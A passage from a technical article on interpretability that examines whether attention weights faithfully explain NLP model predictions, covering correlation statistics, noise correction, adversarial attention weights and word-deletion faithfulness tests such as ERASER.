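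A simple control is to shuffle the attention weights, or set them all equal, and recompute the product. If its correlation with the gradient scores barely drops, the correlation comes from the gradients. The gradients-only version of attention flow, which did almost as well as the combined version on IMDB, is one such control. Another option is to compare the product with a reference that involves no gradients.

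Eggen and colleagues did the latter in 2025 with BERT classifiers for film reviews and news. They masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the drop in the output for the predicted class, then tested whether those tokens alone preserved the prediction. Scores from attention alone did notably worse than gradient-weighted ones. The best gradient-weighted method, which uses the classification token's row of $M_k$, performed about as well as SHAP but needed only one forward and one backward pass. This is evidence for the product, since masking does not inherently favour gradients. But they did not include a gradients-only score, so we can't tell how much the attention weights added.

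They also compared the attention between pairs of words in a few selected sentences with a Shapley measure of how much each pair matters jointly. Raw attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with this measure. The gradients of the attention weights, without the weights themselves, correlated better in more layers and heads. This preliminary analysis suggests that much of the useful information is in the gradient.

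For language models that generate text, the results are less clear. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, scores token $i$ in each layer by

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_c \frac{\partial l}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i v_{ic}\right)$$

where $l$ is the next token's logit, $o_c$ and $v_{ic}$ are the entries of the attention output and the value vector, and $\lambda_i$ is the token's weight. With ordinary attention weights, this would again reduce to the positive part of $a_i v_i$ in the one-layer model. The method's default is to use rescaled query-key products for $\lambda_i$, which loosens the connection.

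The researchers tested Grad-ELLM on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They randomly zeroed token embeddings, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be zeroed, and adjusted the probabilities so that every method removed the same expected number of tokens. Zeroing tokens according to Grad-ELLM's scores produced the largest average change in the output on both models. The average change was 0.919 for Llama and 0.520 for Mistral, compared with 0.768 and 0.507 for raw attention in the last layer.

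Most of the larger gap comes from one of the five datasets, BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and raw attention scored 1.574. Averaged over the other four, raw attention was slightly ahead on that model, 0.567 to 0.550. The researchers also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by choosing the number of layers that scored best for each dataset and model. When they kept the high-scoring tokens instead of removing them, raw attention did marginally better than Grad-ELLM on both models. In a more traditional deletion test on Mistral, raw attention had the best average of all the methods.

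They then repeated the removal and retention tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that zeroing a token could change only the content the heads took from it. Several attribution methods now consistently beat raw attention, but by small margins. On Llama, for example, DeepLIFT scored 0.584 and raw attention 0.569 when the high-scoring tokens stayed in. We would expect this from the one-layer model, where zeroing "film" changes nothing once the weights are frozen, and a method that uses only attention cannot detect this.

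## What a moderate correlation means

Most of the correlations between attention and attribution are moderate. A correlation measures how closely two lists of scores agree, not whether either list is right, so a value like 0.5 doesn't mean that attention is half right. Several quite different patterns in the scores can also produce the same value.

### Putting the coefficients on a common scale

The square of Pearson's r is the share of the variance in one list of scores that a straight-line fit to the other list accounts for. When r is 0.5, this share is 25%, and predicting each token's attribution score from its attention weight would give a typical error only 13% smaller than guessing the average score every time. The square of Spearman's rho is the same share for ranks.

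The square of the correlation r between attention weights and attribution scores is not a share of the model's reasoning. An r of −0.5 has the same square as an r of 0.5, 25%, even though a negative r means that attention tends to rank the tokens in the opposite order from attribution. And if every attribution score were a thousand times larger, the tokens would have a thousand times the effect on the output, but r would stay the same.

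Kendall's tau is easier to interpret because it converts to the share of token pairs that the two lists put in the same order. Without ties, this share is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.4 means that the lists agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated lists.

If the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), each coefficient determines the others. For tau and r, the relation is

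$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)$$

| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r | Share of variance ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 65% |

The tau of 0.44 that Jain and Wallace found on IMDB would correspond to an r of 0.64, which would account for 41% of the variance. A paper that reports a tau of 0.44 and one that reports an r of 0.64 may therefore have found the same level of agreement.

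The conversion can fail badly on real scores, which are rarely normally distributed. In the seven-word film review, where "great" scores far higher than the other words, tau was −0.43. The formula converts this to an r of −0.62, but the actual r was 0.99. The table is good enough to judge whether two papers roughly conflict, but anyone who has the scores should compute both coefficients.

Squaring an average correlation can also understate the average share of variance explained. Suppose r is 0.9 in half the texts and 0.1 in the other half. The mean r is 0.5, which squares to 25%, but the average of the squared correlations is 41%.

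### Four patterns behind the same tau

Suppose a sentiment model reads "Critics praised the brave young actor and director". The table shows three imaginary cases, with each word's rank by attention followed by its rank by attribution. Tau is 0.43 in every case.

| Word | Agreement at the top | Agreement on function words | Shared preference for early words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 3, 5 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
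| praised | 1, 1 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| the | 4, 7 | 7, 7 | 2, 2 |
| brave | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 6, 3 |
| young | 5, 4 | 4, 6 | 4, 5 |
| actor | 6, 8 | 5, 1 | 5, 8 |
| and | 7, 3 | 8, 8 | 8, 7 |
| director | 8, 6 | 6, 4 | 7, 6 |

Both methods rank "praised" first and "brave" second, but their rankings of the other six words are almost unrelated, with a tau of −0.07. The agreement on the top two words is the most favorable result for attention, since most readers only want to know which words mattered most. Top-k overlap shows this agreement, with a value of 1 for the top two words, while chance would give 0.25.

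**Agreement on function words.** Here the methods agree only in ranking "the" and "and" last. They share none of their top two words. A reader learns very little from such agreement, because anyone could have guessed it. Recomputing tau on the content words alone is enough to detect it, and here tau falls to −0.07.

A mean tau of 0.43 can also occur when the two rankings agree on some texts but not on others. For example, two texts of eight words could have taus of 0.93 and −0.07, and the mean would describe neither. Comparing the spread of tau across texts with the spread expected by chance can detect this. If half the texts have a tau of 0.93 and half have −0.07, the standard deviation is 0.50, while unrelated rankings of eight words give 0.29.

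In Jain and Wallace's results, attention and gradients agreed to a similar degree across IMDB reviews, but their agreement varied more across CNN news articles. On IMDB, tau between the two had a standard deviation of 0.06, and chance alone would give about 0.05 for a review of average length, so the mean of 0.43 to 0.44 describes most reviews fairly well. On the CNN news questions, the standard deviation was 0.07, about three times what chance would give for articles of that length, so agreement really was better for some articles than for others.

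The next step is to find out what the texts with poor agreement have in common. Sometimes it is the predicted class, and an average over all classes would hide the difference. On SNLI, where the model classifies how two sentences relate, attention's mean tau with leave-one-out was 0.36 for entailment and 0.34 for neutral pairs, but only 0.16 for contradictions.

Two methods can agree because a third factor affects both. In the last column of the table, both methods favour words near the start of the sentence. Each has a tau of 0.64 with position, which accounts for nearly all of their agreement with each other. Word frequency could have the same effect if both methods gave rare words higher scores.

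Partial correlation estimates how much agreement would remain without the shared cause. If $a$ is attention, $b$ is attribution and $c$ is the third variable, it is

$$r_{ab \cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ac}^2)(1 - r_{bc}^2)}}$$

Suppose attention and attribution correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.6 with word frequency. The partial correlation controlling for frequency is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.22, so frequency accounts for more than half of the original value. The same formula works for tau, and in the example with early words it lowers tau from 0.43 to 0.03.

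Explanation methods can favour certain positions in a text even when the model has learned nothing. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so the classifiers stayed near chance. A method without position bias should have picked each position equally often as the most important one. The researchers measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT on sequences of full stops and commas, it ranged from 0.11 for integrated gradients to 0.53 for the plain gradient. If two methods favour the same end of the text, their scores will correlate whether or not the model has learned anything.

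A second experiment shows how large such a correlation can be. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained many copies of a BERT-style model on ten-word sentences, changing only the random seed. Sentences in one class always contained the name "John", and sentences in the other had a random word in its place. Only the absence of "John" marks the second class, and an attribution method cannot score a missing word.

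For sentences in that class, the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation in one copy still had a Pearson correlation of about 0.7 with the average scores from the other copies. Averaging scores from many copies raises the correlation, as it does with attention heads, so 0.7 corresponds to about 0.5 between two single copies. The highest scores tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The scores around the replaced word may be meaningful, since the model has to detect that the word there isn't "John". The high scores at the beginning and end are harder to explain.

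A partial correlation would miss much of this pattern, because it removes only a straight-line effect and the scores were high at both ends. It is better to subtract the average score at each position, computed over many texts, as Maiorca and colleagues did.

Controlling for a third variable can also remove real agreement. Rare words often carry more meaning than common ones, so a good sentiment model probably relies on them more. If attention and attribution both reflect this, controlling for word frequency would erase part of their real agreement. The partial correlation only measures whether, among words of similar frequency, the methods agree about which ones matter.

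### Correcting for noise

Some disagreement is only measurement noise. Methods that use random sampling, such as LIME and SHAP, give somewhat different scores on each run, and the correlation between two runs measures the method's reliability.

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how noise lowers a correlation, and how to correct for it. If two methods have reliabilities $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$, the estimated correlation between their noise-free scores is

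$$r'_{ab} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}}$$

If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.30/0.73, or about 0.41. Even if the noise-free scores agreed perfectly, the observed correlation would average only about 0.73, the denominator in this correction.

Attention weights and plain gradients contain no sampling noise, because a fixed model in normal use produces the same values every time for the same input. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that it is pointless to check whether a deterministic method gives the same answer twice. Such a method has a reliability of 1, so comparing attention with a sampled attribution method requires a correction only for the attribution method. If that method's reliability is 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.39 after correction.

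The simplest way to estimate a sampled method's reliability is to run it twice with different random seeds and correlate the scores. Another is to split one run's samples into halves and correlate the scores from each half. Because these scores use only half as many samples, their correlation $h$ underestimates the reliability of the full run, which is estimated as $2h/(1+h)$. If the halves correlate at 0.43, the full run's estimated reliability is about 0.60.

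When both methods use sampling, two runs of each give four correlations between the methods. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes, Largely Determine Steady-State Protein Levels in Yeast* uses the geometric mean of all four as the numerator, so the result does not depend on which runs a researcher pairs.

The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological tests with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

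Rouder and colleagues also explain that testing more people makes the estimate more precise, but only more trials per person reduce its downward bias. Similarly, when comparing explanations, averaging over 10,000 texts instead of 500 does not reduce the bias, but taking more samples per text does. Averaging six independent runs would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 0.9, which is usually worth the computing time and better than relying on the correction.

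The formula assumes that the errors of the two methods are unrelated. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) show in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* that shared errors can raise a correlation instead of lowering it. Suppose the noise-free scores of two methods are unrelated and have a variance of 1, and the same random error, with a variance of 0.5, enters both. The observed correlation is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Each method has a reliability of 0.67, so the correction would raise the estimate to 0.50 even though the true correlation is zero. Something like this could happen if researchers ran LIME and a sampling version of SHAP on the same randomly altered texts.

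High reliability is not evidence that a method is right. Tomsett and colleagues use edge detection as a baseline for explaining image classifiers. It marks the outlines in a picture without using the classifier, yet its output is the same every time and often looks much like that of an attribution method. A method that always favours the first token would be just as repeatable, and Spearman's correction would not remove its bias.

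Whether differences between training runs count as noise depends on the claim. Two models with the same accuracy but different seeds may rely on different words, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. This variation is not an error and needs no correction when the claim is about one particular model, but it matters more when the claim is about a kind of model, such as BERT classifiers in general. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) points out that nothing distinguishes one seed from another before training, so a result from a single seed is only one draw. Even so, correcting for seed variation with Spearman's formula would be a mistake, because attention and attribution come from the same trained model and anything peculiar to that model can affect both.

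### From agreement to faithfulness

Suppose a correlation survives all these checks. To conclude from it that attention is faithful, one needs three premises:

1. There is one correct set of importance scores for this prediction.
2. The attribution method comes close to those scores.
3. Attention agrees closely enough with the attribution method to come close to them as well.

The third premise is much more demanding than it looks. Let $p$ be the attribution method's correlation with the correct scores and $q$ its correlation with attention. Attention's own correlation with the correct scores can then lie anywhere between

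$$pq - \sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad pq + \sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}$$

| Attribution with correct scores ($p$) | Attention with attribution ($q$) | Attention with correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 to 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.27 to 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.56 to 0.84 |

In the third row, the attribution scores are good and attention correlates with them fairly well, yet attention may be unrelated to the correct scores. This can happen because attention may share only the errors in the attribution scores, such as overly high scores for early tokens. When attention and attribution have a correlation of 0.5, attention is guaranteed to correlate positively with the correct scores only if attribution's correlation with them is above 0.87.

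Weak agreement is inconclusive for the same reason. If $q$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0.7, attention can still correlate with the correct scores at up to 0.84. Weak agreement is strong evidence against attention only if the attribution method is very accurate.

Two methods can agree perfectly and both miss what a reader wants to know. In the toy sentiment model whose output is capped at 1, saliency and leave-one-out both give "superb" and "moving" a score of zero, although the positive verdict depends on having at least one of them. Methods can also disagree when one of them is exactly right. In the earlier investment model, gradient times input gives the exact contributions, while the plain gradient ranks the two investments in the opposite order. The correlation between the two lists doesn't show which one is right.

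### Should researchers judge attention by agreement?

Neely and colleagues use the term "agreement as evaluation" for judging an explanation method by its correlation with others, and they trace the practice to Jain and Wallace's paper. Jain and Wallace are more cautious than this term suggests. They do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, and they admit that how strong a correlation to demand is subjective. They claim only that consistently weak agreement with several sensible measures "ought to give pause to practitioners".

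This seems right as a warning. Gradients and leave-one-out each have a definite meaning, so if attention matches neither, anyone who reads it as importance should explain what it measures instead. The subjectivity is also unavoidable, because how much correlation to require depends on how good the attribution method is, which is usually unknown. But the warning is only as strong as the case for trusting the other measures. That case was reasonable for the BiLSTM, where gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention. It is much weaker for DistilBERT, where the attribution methods agreed no better with one another than with attention rollout.

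Bastings and Filippova in effect object that if we trust gradients, we should simply use them, and if we don't, agreement with them is worthless. They limit this objection to explanations meant to show a model's developer which input tokens mattered most. They do not endorse a particular attribution method, and they accept that attention may be useful for other purposes. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster with the help of attention that researchers had trained on human input.

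The dilemma leaves out the case where we don't fully trust either method but have reason to think their errors are independent. Agreement between the methods is then evidence for both, just as matching readings from two unreliable thermometers make each reading more credible. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two methods is the product of their correlations with the correct scores. A correlation of 0.5 between the methods therefore means that each has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct scores, assuming neither of those correlations is negative.

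With three methods, one can estimate each method's correlation with the correct scores. Suppose attention correlates at 0.3 with each of two attribution methods, which correlate at 0.5 with each other. If all errors are independent, the estimate is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.3 / 0.5}$, or 0.42, for attention and 0.71 for each attribution method.

This reply is weak because explanation methods are seldom independent. Related methods such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP probably share many errors. In the calculation above, errors shared by the two attribution methods would inflate their correlation of 0.5 and make attention look worse by comparison. Scores that multiply attention by gradients can make attention look better instead, because they agree with gradient methods partly by construction. The middle case therefore exists, but it requires methods that work in different ways, and most published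 comparisons include few of them.

The random-label experiments by Kamp, Bakker and Blok offer some evidence on whether a consensus among methods is informative. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in which positions it favoured also had the most position bias. The same was true of bias towards particular kinds of token in four of the six. However, the methods closest to the rest were not reliably the least biased.

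An outlier is therefore somewhat suspect, but a method's agreement with the majority is only weak evidence that it is right. Even the first finding follows partly from geometry, because if most methods pick positions fairly evenly, the one furthest from them will usually be the one furthest from an even spread. The plain gradient, which was often the outlier, may also have measured sensitivity correctly, since a model trained on random labels could really be more sensitive to tokens at one end of the text.

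Neely and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion, that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention-based explanations. One of their reasons is that attribution methods agree only weakly with each other on transformers. Weak agreement is therefore not evidence against attention in particular, but this doesn't show that agreement would be uninformative if it did occur. Another reason is that similar-looking explanations can have a tau near zero, which is mainly an objection to using rank correlation over all tokens.

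Their strongest reason is that nobody knows whether one ideal ranking exists. They give the example of a model judging whether one of two sentences, "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help", implies the other. The methods highlighted different words, with an average tau of 0.05. If the prediction depends on how "many more" relates to "10,000", it is unclear which phrase should rank higher. Several rankings may be equally faithful, and methods that pick different ones would look worse than they are.

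Their proposed replacement is less convincing. They suggest trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, perhaps along with diagnostic tests. The human check measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They also planned to build artificial data with a single correct ranking, which would better test whether methods can find it.

Jukić and colleagues take the opposite view of the ideal ranking, arguing that one trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a given decision. People may find several explanations convincing, but only one can match what the model did, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Jukić and colleagues admit that using agreement as a test also assumes that most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify. They recommend this test only alongside others.

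A model can have more than one correct ranking. Everything about the investment model is known, and it still has two, one for sensitivity and one for contribution. Different baselines can also produce different correct rankings. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of SHAP, one that replaces absent features with reference values and one that averages over the values those features tend to have given the features that are present. The two can give different scores whenever the features are related, as words in a sentence nearly always are.

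Disagreement does indicate an error when both methods estimate the same quantity. For example, if Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP use the same baseline, their weak agreement on DistilBERT means that at least one of them estimates the SHAP values poorly. Sarpong and Commey likewise consider disagreement informative only when the methods share assumptions, such as the baseline and how they remove features.

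Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why the question is so often left open. Tests of faithfulness can conflict because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, make the same idea precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue that most conflicts are of the second kind. Everyone agrees that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of important words does not specify the claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words would be enough to produce it.

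In the capped sentiment model, "superb" alone gives an output of 1, but the output is still 1 without it. An explanation that highlights only "superb" is therefore perfect as a claim that the word is enough, but completely wrong as a claim that the prediction depends on it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests of these two claims can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third test, which checks whether the scores predict how the output changes, can conflict with both.

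They think the setting can sometimes decide which claim matters. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application has to state its principal reasons. Official guidance accepts two ways to find them, comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the passing mark or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. If people near the passing mark average 35 and 40, the first method gives income as the larger shortfall. If all applicants average 25 and 42, the second gives credit history. Both answers are accurate and allowed, so the setting narrows the choice here but doesn't settle it.

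This resolves much of the conflict between Neely and colleagues and Jukić and colleagues. One model can have many correct rankings, as Neely and colleagues suspect, but a precise question often has only one, as Jukić and colleagues need. Attention is still a problem, because it was never an estimate of any of these quantities. An attention weight accurately records how one head mixed its inputs. It can be wrong only as an answer to some further question, so anyone who offers it as an explanation has to say which question.

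## Testing disagreements by changing the input or the attention

When attention weights and an attribution method rank different words first, researchers can change either the weights or the text and run the model again. Changing the weights while keeping the text the same tests whether the output depends on how the model distributes its attention, while changing the text tests whether the output depends on particular words. Much of the argument over attention as explanation comes from treating results about the weights as results about the words.

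### Shuffled and adversarial attention weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether their BiLSTM's predictions would change if the model attended to other words. They computed the hidden states for a text once, shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times and took the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

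They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but give nearly the same prediction. The search maximised the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights while allowing the output to change by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. The hidden states were again held fixed. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases.

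Clinical notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights on these notes did change the output, probably because a few words were reliable signs of the disease.

A model with one attention layer shows why such alternatives are easy to find. In the earlier example, "film", "awful" and "pretty" had weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and values of 0, −3 and 0.5, which gave an output of −0.55. Weights of 0, 0.30 and 0.70 give the same output, with a divergence of 0.37 from the original. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, which only have to sum to one and produce a single number, so there are far more ways to choose them.

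However, the two sets of weights reach −0.55 in different ways. With the original weights, "awful" contributes −0.60 and "pretty" contributes 0.05. With the alternative weights, they contribute −0.90 and 0.35. Adversarial weights therefore refute the claim that the model had to attend to certain words to make its prediction, but they do not show that the original weights misdescribe how it made this one. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's own attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

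### Four further tests of the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two main objections. The first was that the model learns its attention mechanism together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand breaks a connection that the explanation relies on. The second was that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. They found the evidence on correlations convincing. They proposed four tests, using the same kind of LSTM on six two-class datasets.

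"Attention is not not Explanation" trained the model with the same attention weight on every word. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so the paper dropped both datasets on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It kept SST, which was a borderline case.

"Attention is not not Explanation" compares eight models that differ only in their random seeds, to measure how much attention varies without an adversary. Attention varied surprisingly little on SST. It varied a lot for the negative class of the diabetes data, which makes the adversarial weights found there less impressive.

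**A trained adversary.** Instead of searching separately for each text, they trained a whole second model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. With $\hat y$ for the outputs and $\alpha$ for the attention weights, the adversary $a$ minimised its difference from the original model $b$ as follows:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

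TVD is total variation distance, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries as accurate as the original, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 and an average change in output of only 0.014 to 0.036. Changing the attention usually made the imitation of the outputs less accurate than it did in Jain and Wallace's search, so the weights can change less freely than that search suggested, though they can still change a good deal.

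**Guiding a simpler model.** They took the attention weights from one model and used them, frozen, in a new model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, the new model should benefit. The F1 scores were:

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
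| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, but much worse with the adversary's weights on every dataset except anemia. The original LSTM's attention was therefore far from arbitrary.

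This is good evidence that the LSTM attends to words informative about the label, but weaker evidence that the weights are faithful. Although the IMDb adversary's weights were poor guides, the adversary itself had an F1 score of 0.905. It could attend to uninformative words and still predict well because its hidden states at those positions contained information from the rest of the review. Its attention may describe its own computation as accurately as the original model's attention describes the original's. The simple model can't be used to test this because it has no access to context.

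### Removing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked whether larger attention weights have larger effects. They set some of a trained model's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and measured the change in the output. Their models classified reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. Some attended to words and others to whole sentences.

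Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near ties. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. The next table shows how often each removal changed the predicted class in recurrent models that attend to sentences, as a percentage of test texts:

| Which removal changed the prediction | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
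|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest weight | 8.7 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Only the random weight | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Either one | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 89.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals affected the prediction, it was usually the removal of the highest weight. In most texts neither removal affected it, perhaps because several sentences each contained enough evidence for the prediction.

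Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one after another, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared four rankings: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of attention weight and gradient.

Attention did better than the random order but often much worse than the gradient. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In 10 of those models, it needed fewer on more than half the texts. The product often did slightly better than the gradient. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

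The gradient's advantage probably comes partly from its sign. In "pretty awful film", removing words in order of attention deletes "film" first, which makes the output more negative (−1.83), and the prediction changes only after "awful" is removed too. By gradient, "awful" is the strongest support for the negative class, and removing it alone raises the output to 0.06. Attention weights have no sign, so some removals go to words that oppose the prediction or dilute its support.

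In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item ranked first by the gradient changed the prediction less often than removing the item ranked first by attention. The gradient was therefore no better at identifying the single most important item, and its advantage came from texts that needed several removals to change the prediction.

These experiments test whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the final attention layer, but not whether it identifies the input words that matter, since a recurrent network can spread one word's information over many positions. Serrano and Smith found that the recurrent models needed far more removals than models that mixed only neighbouring words, which suggests that the recurrent models did spread information this way. They did not test transformers.

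### Deleting words

Deleting words from the text avoids this difficulty, because it acts on the words that the explanation highlights. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines two measures. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-scoring tokens:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ without } r)$$

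$$\text{sufficiency} = p_c(x) - p_c(r \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because deleting its tokens lowers the probability of the predicted class, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone nearly preserve that probability. To avoid relying on one cut-off, *ERASER* averages each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

A deletion curve plots the probability after each deletion. The curve should fall quickly when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted first, and stay high until near the end when the lowest-scoring tokens are deleted first. Comprehensiveness is the drop on the first curve after $k$ deletions, and sufficiency is the drop on the second curve when only $k$ tokens remain.

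Suppose a model scores the four words "plot", "dull", "badly" and "acted". Its logit for "negative" starts at −1, and "dull" adds 2, "badly" 1.5, "acted" 0.5 and "plot" nothing. Attention ranks them plot, dull, acted, badly, and saliency ranks them dull, badly, acted, plot. The top two words of each ranking have only "dull" in common, so top-k overlap is 0.5. The probability of "negative" after each deletion is:

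| Words deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, highest first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Saliency, highest first | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Attention, lowest first | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Saliency, lowest first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

For the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.22 for attention and 0.57 for saliency, and sufficiency is 0.22 for attention and 0.03 for saliency. Saliency is better on both. If "plot" had added 1.5 and "badly" had added nothing, the overlap would still be 0.5, but attention would have scored better. Deletion can therefore show which method picked the more influential words when the overlap cannot.

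The two curves can also favour different methods, as they did in *ERASER*'s results. *ERASER* used a classifier with a single attention layer on top of BERT and an LSTM on five datasets. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all five, but attention had slightly better sufficiency on four. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores, while that of gradients was 0.059. LIME was best on both measures throughout, partly because it computes its scores by deleting words.

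### The problem of unfamiliar text

A drop in probability after deleting words is hard to interpret if the remaining text is unlike anything in the training data. A review that has lost half its words may be gibberish, and the probability may drop for that reason rather than because those particular words are missing.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how serious this can be. It added a detector for texts cut for the test, so that the model could behave differently on them. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the F1 score stayed at 58.2, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random scores. Ordinary models have no such detector, but the result shows that a model's behaviour on cut texts need not match its behaviour on complete ones.

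One reply is to retrain the model on texts with the same share of tokens removed, so that such texts are no longer unusual. *ERASER* mentions a method of this kind, called ROAR, but reuses the existing model. Retraining tests whether the deleted words held information about the label that a new model cannot get from the remaining words, rather than whether the original model relied on them. If "superb" and "moving" each reveal the label, a retrained model can learn to use whichever remains, even if the original relied on only one.

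Soft masking, the random zeroing of embeddings used to test Grad-ELLM, keeps the original model. As *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes it, the sufficiency test keeps each token with probability $s_i$, its score between 0 and 1, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the original and new output distributions, and $\Delta_0$ is this distance when all embeddings are zero, the two results are

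$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher is better for both. This only partly answers the objection, because each masked text still has some tokens missing entirely.

In the sufficiency test, soft masking also favours methods with high average scores, since they keep more of the text. In an earlier version of the same paper, random scores on IMDb reviews kept about 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Attention kept 17 words and scored 0.052, and the standard gradient methods kept 18 to 21 and scored about 0.09. Random scores beat all of these methods, probably because they kept about four times as many words.

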